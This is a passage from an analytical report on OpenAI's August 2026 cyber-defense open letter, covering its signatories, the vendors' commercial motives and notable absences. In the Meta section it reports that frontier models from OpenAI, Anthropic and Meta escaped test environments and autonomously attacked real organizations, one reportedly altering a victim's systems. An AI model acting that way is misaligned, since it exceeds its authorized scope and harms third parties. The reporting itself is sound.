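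Some of that cooperation began before the letter. Eight days before it came out, Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced a program to protect critical infrastructure with "virtual patches". A virtual patch is a rule in the network's security equipment that blocks attempts to exploit a flaw, so that the vulnerable machine can keep running until its operator can safely repair it. The program builds on the company's existing work with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory, and its new partners include Mitsubishi Electric and Health-ISAC, through which health organizations share information about threats. Because Siemens was already working with a prominent signatory on the problem the letter describes, its absence from the list is weak evidence that it lacks interest in the subject.

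The program is also a reason not to conclude that the signatories lack industrial expertise. But a large general vendor with an industrial product line can't fully replace dedicated industrial specialists, and the letter would have carried more weight with plant operators if Dragos or Claroty had signed it.

### The case that the letter is sales promotion

SiliconANGLE observed that most of the vendors on the list already sell AI security products. It gave no count, but the claim is plausible because many of the younger companies sell little else.

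The letter's advice closely matches the signatories' products. XBOW and RunSybil offer the continuous testing the letter recommends, and Okta and 1Password sell the access controls. Tenable helps customers find their riskiest weaknesses, Snyk and Corridor check code for flaws, and the consultancies provide hands-on help. The signatories also ask governments to fund cyber defense, and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments support "through trusted security providers and partners". Many of the companies that signed could expect to be among those providers.

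Several vendors used their announcements to promote products. 1Password (2026) quoted the letter's warning that ordinary security will not be enough, then presented its Privileged Access, Environments, Developer Watchtower and Credential Broker. It ended by inviting readers to explore another product, Unified Access. Sophos described its Fusion system as the industry's "most complete" of its kind. SpecterOps sells software for finding dangerous paths to an organization's most important assets. Its co-founder argued in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense* (Frank, 2026) that boards should measure progress by how many of these paths they have closed.

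The business ties to OpenAI go beyond shared marketing. On 3 September, a week after the letter, OpenAI announced that partners in its Daybreak Defense Network were introducing more than 35 products and services that use Daybreak's models. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* invites security companies to combine those models with their own "products, expertise, and customer relationships". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* lists Cisco and Okta, both signatories, among the companies involved.

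OpenAI could not have arranged 35 products in a week. Frank and Sophos both mentioned their membership of OpenAI's partner program when explaining why they signed, so at least some vendors endorsed the letter while preparing to sell services based on OpenAI's models. OpenAI did little to separate the letter from the product. SecurityWeek reported that the company accompanied the letter with an offer to let organizations test their defenses using its models, with help from authorized partners. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the product's main page, advertises $1 billion in credits and links to an application form under the letter's web address.

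Some of the signatories also have financial ties to each other. flyingpenguin points out that OpenAI is a customer of Outtake, and that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks have personally invested in Outtake.

John Gallagher of Viakoo gave the harshest version of this criticism. In *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI's Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* (Alger, 2026), he said that the purpose seemed to be "self-serving PR", and perhaps to shift liability from AI developers to the organizations about to be attacked. He added that a company that releases ever more capable models while warning of disaster within months could look "like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers".

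The comparison fits OpenAI much better than it fits Fortinet or Check Point, which did not build the models that make attacks easier. Those two companies have the same conflict of interest as any company that sells protection. Chris Hughes, of the AI security company Noma, described it more exactly when he told Alger that cloud providers, AI labs and security vendors all want security to become a business priority because that brings them revenue.

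Neither critic is neutral. Gallagher called automated repair across all types of connected devices the "only viable countermeasure", and Viakoo's business is securing such devices. All seven people Alger quoted work for companies that sell security or data protection, and none of those companies is a known signatory. Like the vendors that signed, most of the seven said AI was making attacks faster, and several also recommended the kind of defense their employers provide.

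### The case for taking the vendors seriously

A company can profit from a warning and still be right. Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, had earlier predicted that attackers would adopt AI faster than defenders. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* called his prediction "partly a sales pitch" and also "a remarkable reality check". Security vendors monitor the computers and networks of thousands of customers, so they often see new attack methods before governments or the victims' own staff do. It would be strange to leave them out of a warning about cyberattacks.

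CrowdStrike's data are the best example, although its 88% figure has a narrower meaning than SiliconANGLE gave it. CrowdStrike (2026) found that, where somebody had published a sample exploit, 88% of the exploitation it saw came within 48 hours of the release. The figure does not show what proportion of published exploits were ever used. In one case in April, the company detected widespread use of a Linux exploit a day after publication, although about 94% of the events in the first 24 hours looked like people testing the public code. An organization that installs patches once a month cannot keep up with attackers this fast, which is reason enough for the letter's call for urgency.

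But CrowdStrike also says that this pattern began before frontier AI models arrived, and it expects those models to shorten the time further. The data therefore do not establish that AI is the reason defenders have so little time.

Another result from the same research fits the letter less well. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that overall intrusion activity rose only about 4%, compared with 27% a year earlier. The two figures are not strictly comparable because CrowdStrike had started including automated attacks in its count. CrowdStrike attributed the slower growth to attackers running fewer but more complex campaigns. The figures show no sign yet of attacks becoming "far more widespread". To its credit, CrowdStrike published the result even though it was unhelpful to its sales.

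Palo Alto Networks reported that it had used frontier models to find more than 14,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. Attackers with similar models could presumably find many of the same flaws. This supports the letter more directly than CrowdStrike's figure does, because it concerns what AI can now do. However, a vulnerability is not an attack, and the company did not say in its announcement how many were serious.

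The vendors can also argue that selling products gets expertise to people who lack it. A small water utility cannot do much with access to a powerful model if nobody there knows how to use it. Sophos makes this point and says it protects more than 625,000 customers, many of them small, so improving its products can help many organizations at once. To explain why Prophet Security signed, *Collective Cyber Defense* (Sreekanti, 2026) points to hospitals, utilities and school districts with security teams of one to four people. "Those teams are our customers," Sreekanti wrote. That sentence could be quoted as proof of a commercial motive or as proof that Prophet knows whom it needs to help.

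Some of the signatories had also given away useful work long before the letter. SpecterOps offers a free edition of BloodHound, its tool for mapping how an intruder could move through a network, and when it retired a training course it released the materials for free, according to Frank. Sophos and another company, ReversingLabs, published a dataset of 20 million files in 2020 for research on detecting malware. Trail of Bits and OpenAI founded Patch the Planet, which helps widely used open-source projects, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. Free tools can attract paying customers, but defenders can use them without buying anything.

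1Password included its researchers' finding that patches written by AI failed to fix the flaw, introduced a new one, or both, in 53.9% of cases. That figure should make buyers cautious about AI, and it seems to support the signatories' repeated advice to verify fixes.

### Evidence that could tell the two readings apart

The names alone do not show why these companies signed, because a vendor hoping for sales and a vendor alarmed by what its analysts were seeing would both have done so. Many probably had both motives. The prospect of sales explains well why signing was an easy decision, but it does not show that the warning was wrong.

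The vendors' actions after August would be better evidence. It would be hard to call their support mere promotion if they published the letter's proposed measures of progress for hospitals and utilities that pay little or nothing, and the results improved. The early signs are mixed. OpenAI describes the Defense Network's 35 products as a way to bring its models to "the enterprise", which suggests customers with budgets, while its separate subsidies are for defenders with few resources.

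It would also help to know what OpenAI told vendors when it asked for their support. An offer linking the letter to partner program membership would make the commercial explanation much stronger, but no public evidence suggests that OpenAI made one. If Dragos or Claroty was invited and declined, its reasons would be more informative than the agreement of another company that sells AI-run testing.

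Attack data from organizations with less to sell could test the forecast. Insurers have records of their customers' claims, and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation monitors attacks across the internet. A sharp rise in these figures would show that the warning deserved attention, whatever the vendors' reasons for giving it.

Supporting measures that cost them money would be a harder test for the vendors. Hughes told Alger that appeals will not improve security without market and regulatory incentives, which could apply to security companies' own products. Those products have flaws and suffer breaches like any others. flyingpenguin notes that F5 disclosed in October 2025 that state-backed intruders had maintained access to one of its development systems and taken source code. A vendor could show that it takes the letter's advice seriously by publishing how long it takes to fix flaws in its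 own products.

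## The banks, payment firms and other companies that signed

Twenty of the 128 organizations on the stored list (16%) are financial companies. No other industry that mostly buys security products, rather than selling them, has nearly as many. Outside finance and technology, the list includes few companies from any one industry. General Motors is the only carmaker, for example. SiliconANGLE nevertheless called the list "unusually broad for a document of this kind".

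Most of these companies would have to pay for what the letter recommends, so commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the banks' signatures than for the vendors'. However, several of the financial signatories also do business with OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The 20 financial companies

| Function | Signatories | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Citi, Capital One, U.S. Bank, Fifth Third, BBVA, Nationwide Building Society | Take deposits, make loans and handle customers' payments |
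| Payment and processing firms | Visa, Mastercard, Fiserv, FIS, Block | Connect banks and shops for card payments (Visa, Mastercard), run account and payment software for banks (Fiserv, FIS), or offer payment services to small businesses and individuals (Block) |
| Shared market infrastructure | DTCC, The Clearing House | Complete trades in US shares and bonds (DTCC) and move money between banks (The Clearing House) |
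| Investment firms | Citadel, ExodusPoint, Advent | Run hedge funds (Citadel, ExodusPoint) or buy whole companies (Advent) |
| Share trading for individuals | Robinhood | Runs a trading app |
| Insurance and credit data | Zurich, Marsh, TransUnion | Insure against losses (Zurich), arrange insurance for businesses (Marsh), or keep records of how people repay debts (TransUnion) |

Four of the six banks are American. BBVA is Spanish, and Nationwide is a British lender owned by its members and unrelated to the American insurer of the same name. A seventh bank, National Australia Bank, was listed on the page, but its name was later removed.

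The two infrastructure companies are less famous than Visa or Citi, but a failure at either could do more damage because so many other institutions depend on them. The danger was already worrying US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that advanced models had increased banks' fears of an outage that would hamper their ability to send money. The Clearing House operates some of these payment rails, the systems that carry money between banks. Its owners are large banks, including some, such as JPMorgan, that did not sign in their own names.

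Fiserv and FIS also matter because many community banks keep their customers' accounts on the two companies' software. No community banks are among the 20, but Fiserv and FIS can help protect them by fixing flaws in that software. When OpenAI announced its $1 billion in support on 3 September, it included community and regional banks among the defenders with limited resources.

Mastercard buys a great deal of security but also sells some, so it could almost have gone in the previous section's table of security vendors. It bought the threat intelligence company Recorded Future in 2024. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Launches Cybersecurity Deal With Cloudflare* describes a partnership that combines monitoring from Recorded Future and RiskRecon, another Mastercard business, with products from Cloudflare, which also signed the letter.

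### One carmaker and four technology companies

Five signatories come from transport and commerce:

- General Motors makes cars.
- Uber runs an app for rides and deliveries.
- Flexport arranges freight shipments for other companies.
- Shopify provides software for online shops.
- GoDaddy registers web addresses and hosts websites.

Only one carmaker is known to have signed. flyingpenguin listed Ford, Stellantis, Toyota, Volkswagen, BMW, Mercedes, Tesla, Hyundai and Rivian as absent from the 116-name version, and none of them had joined by the 128-name version. Reporters identified no carmakers among the later additions, but most of the new names got no press attention, so the longer list could include a second carmaker.

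Carmakers have good reason to worry about cyberattacks. In 2025 an attack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month. But General Motors was the only carmaker that signed the letter, and it has not publicly explained why it signed when others did not. Its signature alone doesn't show what the industry thinks of the letter.

The other four are technology companies that work in transport or commerce. Shopify and GoDaddy serve shopkeepers but are not retailers themselves, and flyingpenguin found Walmart, Target and Home Depot missing from the signatories. Flexport was the only logistics company it found. So the signatories from outside the technology industry were mainly financial companies, along with General Motors.

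### Why finance is so well represented

Neither OpenAI nor the financial companies have said why so many of them signed. Published sources establish several facts that could help explain it, but any link between those facts and a company's decision to sign is inference.

Financial companies were among the first customers for restricted cyber models. In April, OpenAI named 17 participants in its trusted access program, eight of them banks or investment firms. In May, it extended access to dozens of European companies. *OpenAI gives European companies access to its latest models to bolster resilience* (Sandle, 2026), a Reuters report, lists BBVA among them. Visa and Fifth Third joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing. At least five of the 20 financial signatories therefore had early access through OpenAI or Anthropic: Citi, U.S. Bank, BBVA, Visa and Fifth Third.

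In June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing to power, water, hardware, healthcare and communications, which it said were poorly represented in the first group, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos*. Finance was not on that list, so OpenAI probably had contacts at several large banks, and fewer at manufacturers, when it was collecting names.

But early access cannot be the whole explanation. Of the eight financial companies OpenAI named in April, only Citi and U.S. Bank are on the 128-name list. The other six, including JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, had the same access but are not on the list.

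A second possible reason is that little in OpenAI's text would have surprised a bank's security chief by August, because regulators had already given bankers the same warning. In April the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called the chief executives of the largest US banks to an extraordinary meeting about Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic was sharing through Glasswing. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Fed then went at least three months without access to the model, while other institutions used the time to start patching. A month after the meeting, a group of trade associations asked for immediate federal action on AI-enabled attacks. Their letter, posted on the website of the American Fintech Council, a financial technology group, as *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), says that AI is making flaws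 quicker and cheaper to find and putting more pressure on slow, labor-intensive patching.

The remaining explanations are mostly common sense, and no source connects any of them with the decision to sign. Criminals often attack financial companies because they hold money. Regulators can punish a bank for weak security, so much of the letter's advice describes work that banks must do anyway. Large banks also have big security budgets, so they have staff with time to read a proposal from OpenAI and get it approved.

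The danger of attack and close regulation don't explain well why large financial firms signed. Hospitals are also frequent targets and closely regulated, yet flyingpenguin found none among the signatories. Large financial firms differ from hospitals more in their money and existing contacts with the AI companies, so these are probably the more important reasons, but they don't explain why Citi signed and JPMorgan did not.

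### What the signatories have said

The signing banks and payment firms do not appear to have published statements about the letter, nor does General Motors. Several security vendors explained their support, as Frank did for SpecterOps. The difference is not surprising, because a bank has little to gain from telling its customers to expect a wave of attacks.

Even the payments trade press paid little attention to the payment firms that signed. *Tech Giants Call for Cybersecurity Consortium to Deal with AI Threats* (Grant, 2026) named AI developers, a chipmaker and security companies as signatories, but not Visa, Mastercard or any other payment firm.

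Some of the companies had discussed the subject earlier, however. The most informative account is Visa's, published in June. In *What AI means for the future of cybersecurity*, Taneja and Kumaraswamy (2026), Visa's president of technology and its chief information security officer, described testing the company's systems with Mythos through Glasswing. The model found new vulnerabilities, some of which it rated critical, and was particularly good at spotting flaws that become more serious in combination. They wrote that "our defenses held", because other protections, such as dividing the network into separate parts, would have stopped an attacker from exploiting the critical flaws.

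Visa was judging its own defenses and has a strong incentive to reassure the banks and shops that depend on it. The article also doesn't say how many flaws were found at Visa. Still, it contains a more useful lesson than the letter does. Taneja and Kumaraswamy say that finding a flaw is now easier than confirming that an attacker could really use it, fixing it, and proving that the attack no longer works. Visa has released its tool for this work, the Visa Vulnerability Agentic Harness, as open source, so other companies can inspect and adapt it. People review the findings and decide how to fix the flaws, and AI agents then check the patches.

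Visa also expected other models to catch up with Mythos quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. The letter's warning rests on the same expectation, so Visa's support for the letter is at least consistent with what the company was saying two months earlier.

Visa also had a commercial reason to be friendly. On 11 June, Financial IT's *Visa Partners With OpenAI to Enable Secure Payments* (2026) announced a collaboration that would let people pay with Visa when AI agents shop for them through OpenAI. The deal would be worth much less if customers thought AI agents were a security risk. There is no evidence that the deal was connected to the letter.

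In June, Fifth Third's finance chief, Bryan Preston, said he thought Anthropic had invited the bank into Glasswing because of its role in the payment system, according to PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. Fifth Third runs the prepaid card program through which many Americans receive federal benefits, and it processes payments for US Customs and payrolls for employers. That role explains why an AI company would want to protect the bank, but not what the bank thought of OpenAI's appeal.

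Mastercard's earlier statements come closest to the language of the letter. Kiersten Todt, its head of cybersecurity partnerships, called security a "collective responsibility" in an interview, *A cyber policy expert’s take on building trust and resilience in cybersecurity* (Hyman, 2025). In an article about the 2026 Black Hat security conference, Mastercard quoted a speaker who discussed the Hugging Face breach and said fully automated attacks "are real now".

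### Past breaches and the missing data

flyingpenguin objects that the letter "contains no incident data" although many of its signatories have been through serious incidents. Two of its examples are financial companies. Capital One suffered a breach of 106 million records in 2019 and paid an $80 million penalty to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. TransUnion disclosed in August 2025 that a breach had affected 4.4 million people.

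The blog also lists technology companies that signed, including the data storage company Snowflake, Okta, Oracle and CrowdStrike. Attackers broke into Snowflake customers' accounts in 2024 and into Okta's customer support system in 2023. In 2025, Oracle disputed reports that its cloud service had been breached. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update, rather than an attack, crashed millions of Windows computers.

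Uber is also on the list. For about a year, it concealed a 2016 breach that affected 57 million people, and it later paid $148 million to settle with US states.

A past breach doesn't disqualify a company from signing. Almost any group of 128 large organizations would include some victims, and victims may have learned more than companies that have been lucky. A stronger complaint is that the signatories left out evidence that would have helped their case. The Capital One intruder got in through a misconfigured firewall and then used overly broad permissions. The Snowflake attackers used stolen passwords on accounts that had no second login check. The letter lists misconfigurations, excessive permissions and weak authentication as longstanding weaknesses, and a sentence about either case would have shown readers the damage they can do.

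These incidents are one to ten years old, though, so they would not have supported the forecast that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread" within months. For that, the signatories would have needed recent figures, such as how many attacks Citi or Visa blocks each month, how many of those show signs of AI, and how quickly attackers try a newly published flaw. Zurich and Marsh could have added trends in insurance claims, which flyingpenguin also found missing.

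The companies may have had legal reasons to keep quiet. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle, a new government hub for banks. If sharing with a government hub carries that risk, a bank's lawyers would see more risk in publishing the same information on OpenAI's website. Banks also exchange threat information privately through an industry body called FS-ISAC, so the lack of public figures does not mean that they share nothing.

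The letter also does not ask the banks and other companies to publish figures on attacks against them. Its requests about sharing threat information are addressed to security companies, governments and frontier AI companies, not to "every organization", the group that includes banks and carmakers. Combined figures from several banks would have hidden which bank had suffered which attack, and would have given the other organizations the letter addresses a better reason to believe its timetable.

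## Meta and xAI, the absences the press noticed

Ynet appears to be the only news organization that reported Meta and xAI missing from the letter, and neither company appears to have explained its absence. Meta signed another open letter, published in July 2026, and so did SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Those signatures make some of the obvious explanations for the August absences less likely.

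### What Ynet reported

On 30 August, Ynet published a Hebrew report under a headline that begins *Tech giants in a joint warning*. Ginzburg (2026) asks in the subheading which companies are missing from the list, and answers in one sentence of the article that Meta and Musk's xAI stand out by their absence.

The sentence is accurate for the 128-name list, which does not include Meta, xAI or SpaceX. The New York Times report in The Irish Times mentioned that Meta's models had broken into another organization's systems during a test, much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's had, but did not mention that Meta was the only one of the three that had not signed.

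Either company could have joined later, since reporters identified only a few of the names that OpenAI added after the first days. But a late signature from Meta or SpaceX would probably have attracted attention, since a trade site mentioned Nokia's. When TechInformed described the longer list, it named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but neither of the two companies whose absence Ynet had noted. This is weak evidence that they were still absent in September.

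### The July letter on open-weight models

On 24 July, five weeks before OpenAI's letter, a group of technology companies published a letter about open-weight models. The US government was considering how to respond to powerful Chinese open-weight models, and the signatories wanted it to avoid "premature restrictions". Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the text and the final list of names. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed by 3 August, and Microsoft has since stopped adding names.

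In the table, the July column follows that final list and the August column follows the 128-name list.

| Company | July letter on open weights | August letter on cyber defense |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Signed at the start | Signed |
| Hugging Face | Signed at the start | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed, as Amazon Web Services |
| OpenAI | Signed within about a day | Signed |
| Google | Signed within about three days | Signed |
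| Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |
| Meta | Signed at the start | Not listed |
| Nvidia | Signed at the start | Not listed |
| Mistral | Signed at the start | Not listed |
| xAI | Signed after the first day, as SpaceX | Not listed |

xAI's row is easy to get wrong, because the name "xAI" is not on the July list. The company had become part of SpaceX, and the parent signed.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the companies in the last four rows. The July list is final, while the 128-name list was captured in its first day or so and kept growing afterward. If Microsoft's list had closed on its first day, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX would all have been missing from it.

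### What happened to the companies missing in July

The July letter began with 25 signatories. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the three biggest companies missing. The Next Web wrote that "the absences say as much as the signatures" and suggested that the three had a motive for not signing, since they mainly sell access to closed models and would gain if Washington blocked Chinese competitors that give their models away.

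The motive was plausible, but two of the three companies signed within days. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported OpenAI's signature about a day after the letter's publication, when Google had not yet signed. Google had signed by Monday, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

There had been signs that the absences meant little. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "glad to see" the support for open models. It also noted that SpaceX had not signed, although its chief executive, Elon Musk, had replied "This has my full support" to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's post about the letter. SpaceX was on the list by 3 August.

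Anthropic is the only one of the three whose reasons are known, because it published them. In a statement on the company's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that he agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open models widen access to AI, give customers more control and increase competition in at least some uses.

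Amodei rejected its claim that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards. He also rejected its claim that broad access to AI's capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, and gave biology as his example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, and to use the results to settle the question.

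That position is compatible with Anthropic's signature in August. OpenAI's letter says only that the worldwide spread of cyber capabilities "can be" a net positive, and it calls for "responsible model access" for defenders rather than access for everyone. Anthropic's statement shows that when it refused to sign in July, its disagreement was much narrower than an objection to giving defenders powerful AI.

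The July episode is a good reason to distrust explanations of Meta's and xAI's absence based only on business interest. The Next Web gave that kind of explanation, and it proved wrong about OpenAI and Google within a weekend. But by the time Ynet published, Meta and SpaceX had had about three days to join, roughly as long as Google took in July. If Ginzburg checked the live page that day, slow paperwork is a somewhat weaker explanation for them than it was for OpenAI.

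### Open weights as an explanation for Meta

Meta is known for releasing open-weight models, while OpenAI's letter asks governments to expand trusted access programs, which work only if a developer keeps control of its model. Perhaps Meta saw the letter as promoting the way its competitors do business.

Support for open weights did not prevent an organization from signing the August letter. Hugging Face signed both letters, although its website distributes open-weight models and it depends on them more directly than Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. Hugging Face had its own reasons to cooperate with OpenAI after the July breach, so its decision alone would not settle the matter. But at least 30 of the 128 organizations on the August list had also signed in July, including IBM, Dell, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

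The two texts also agree on the most important point for cyber defense. The July letter says that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". OpenAI's second principle is very similar. Meta had therefore already endorsed the August letter's central idea by signing the July letter, which treated open models as one way to provide that access.

According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued on 28 July that putting "personal superintelligence" in many people's hands would help to stop a few companies and governments from controlling the future. A month later, the signatories of OpenAI's letter made a similar argument, writing that no single company should control the future. Zuckerberg had little reason to object to that statement, though he might have doubted that OpenAI meant it.

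A narrower version of the explanation remains plausible. Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and SpaceX signed in July but not in August, and none of them is known to run a trusted access program like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Governments that sped up such programs would help OpenAI and Anthropic first, so the other four may have seen less reason to sign, without objecting to anything in the text. However, IBM and Dell are not known to run such programs either, and they signed. OpenAI may also have had fewer contacts at the missing companies. Four companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

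### Meta's own security incident

Meta had a more immediate reason to be careful about a public statement on AI and hacking. In the first week of August it confirmed that one of its models had broken into another organization's systems during a test. Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with the first report.

The model was Muse Spark 1.1. According to a 7 August letter from the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), it was taking part in a "capture the flag" exercise, a hacking test in which the goal is to find hidden data. Irregular, the company running the test, had failed to block the model's access to the internet. The model then exploited a vulnerability to get into the systems of a real organization, which Meta has not named.

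Irregular had also supplied the test environment in which Anthropic's models reached three real organizations. An Irregular spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to a Reuters report in the Australian newspaper Shepparton News. Reuters also repeated The Information's claim that Muse Spark had altered the victim's internal systems. Meta was less specific in the statement Reuters quoted. It said that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside service, much as other developers' models had done, and that the company was investigating.

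The senator's letter described the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously launching unauthorized attacks. While OpenAI was collecting signatures for the open letter, Meta was still investigating a recent breach and facing a senator's questions about it. Its lawyers might reasonably have advised against signing a public letter on the subject.

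But OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and they were in the same position as Meta or a worse one. OpenAI's models had escaped even though nobody had left a connection open by mistake. Embarrassment may have influenced Meta, but it cannot explain why Meta acted differently from the other two unless Meta was much more cautious. Nothing in its behavior over the previous month suggests that it was. It had joined one public campaign on AI policy, and some of its most senior researchers had joined another.

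### Meta's researchers and "Pacing the Frontier"

That other campaign was "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July. It asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately if that becomes necessary. Its signatories were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

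Unlike the other two letters, it carried the names of employees rather than companies. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so did Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk.

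A copy of the list made on the first day, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows how the signatures were distributed:

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| All signatories | 1,134 |

Meta's share was only about 5%, but it included the company's most senior scientist. The signatures show that people near the top of Meta's AI research were willing to warn the public about advanced AI alongside colleagues from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not what Meta thought as a company. An employee can sign a personal statement without asking the communications department, but adding Meta's name to OpenAI's page would have required approval from someone authorized to speak for the company. The subjects also differ, and a researcher can worry about AI that builds its own successors without having an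 opinion on how a water utility should patch its computers.

Mowshowitz wrote that the only leading developer "conspicuously missing" was SpaceX, with its xAI business, "or what is left of it". Unlike Meta, therefore, xAI neither signed OpenAI's letter nor had a prominent group of employees on the July statement.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Meta has an indirect connection to the August list through Scale AI, which signed both the July and August letters. In 2025 Meta agreed to buy a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work.

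Scale AI's signature does not count as Meta's. Meta is a shareholder without votes, so it does not decide which public letters Scale AI signs, and Scale AI sells its services to other organizations that may care about its independence. Both companies signed the July letter under their own names, so Meta evidently did not regard Scale AI's signature as a substitute for its own.

If Meta had strongly opposed OpenAI's letter, it might have tried to discourage Scale AI, in which it had invested billions of dollars, from signing. Scale AI did sign, so either Meta did not object strongly or Scale AI did not ask. The second possibility is realistic enough that the signature is weak evidence of Meta's opinion.

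### xAI as part of SpaceX

Ynet called the missing company xAI, but SpaceX had absorbed xAI earlier in 2026, and the press had started to call the AI business SpaceXAI. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) used that name in July. SpaceX had also gone public, and Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* gave its Nasdaq symbol as SPCX.

Since the merger, SpaceX has been the developer of the Grok models, which makes it a frontier AI company in the letter's sense. It also runs the Starlink satellite internet service and launches satellites for the US government. The letter lists "the infrastructure that powers the internet" among the systems at risk. SpaceX would have been an unusual signatory because it could have spoken both as a developer of the technology behind the warning and as an operator of infrastructure that attackers might target.

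SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, which both signed, under agreements reportedly worth $1.25 billion and $920 million a month respectively, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*. These deals make it hard to explain the absence by competition with AI developers in general. In July, Musk told a critic that he would never cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly, "even as a competitor".

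### Musk's dispute with OpenAI

His relationship with OpenAI was much worse. Musk helped found OpenAI and later sued it, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages from the defendants, who included Microsoft. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and undo the company's for-profit status.

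In May, a jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, as Fortune (2026) reported. Musk called this "a calendar technicality" and repeated his claim that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had stolen a charity. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

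xAI had brought a separate case, accusing OpenAI of hiring its employees and encouraging them to bring trade secrets with them. On 15 June a federal judge dismissed it for the second time and did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that the judge did not think asking new employees about their past work amounted to encouraging theft.

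So Musk and his AI company had both lost to OpenAI in court within about three months of the letter. The simplest explanation for xAI's absence is that Musk did not want his company's name on OpenAI's website, under a warning whose best-known phrase echoes an essay by a man he had just accused of stealing a charity. This is an inference, since Musk has not said so and no one with direct knowledge has been quoted saying so.

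His other public statements that summer make the inference more plausible, because they suggest that he did not object to cooperation on AI security as such. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026) on 23 July, he proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to "discuss any safety and security issues". He also proposed that they review each other's most advanced models before release, with the government as a last resort. The same month he endorsed a framework for governing frontier AI from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In September, after the letter, he supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in AI development. He was willing to agree with Google and Anthropic on these subjects, so OpenAI's role as organizer is one of the few things that set the August letter apart.

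The July letter is the best evidence against the inference, because the lawsuits did not keep SpaceX from signing it. Musk had sued both Microsoft, which hosted the letter on its website, and OpenAI, which had signed by the second day, before SpaceX joined. Musk may have felt differently about a letter that OpenAI wrote and controlled, or he may have made an exception in July for Huang, whose company makes the chips that SpaceX's AI business needs.

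The dispute may also have kept OpenAI from inviting SpaceX to sign. OpenAI chose which organizations to approach before publication, and its staff may not have seen much point in asking a company whose chief executive had tried to have OpenAI's removed. OpenAI may also not have invited Meta, which had spent the previous year hiring OpenAI's researchers, including Zhao. OpenAI could clear up much of the uncertainty by saying whether it invited either company.

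## Apple, Nvidia, JPMorgan and other early-access partners that did not sign

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic named 23 outside organizations as early partners in their programs for restricted cyber models. Thirteen of them are on the letter's list of 128 signatories. The ten that did not sign include Apple, Nvidia and JPMorgan, and flyingpenguin bases an argument on their absence. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the letter, which asks governments to expand the two companies' programs, but nearly half of the early partners did not.

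The blog's numbers are almost right, but the split is mostly between banks and everyone else. There is no public sign that any of the ten objected to the programs.

### What the programs offer

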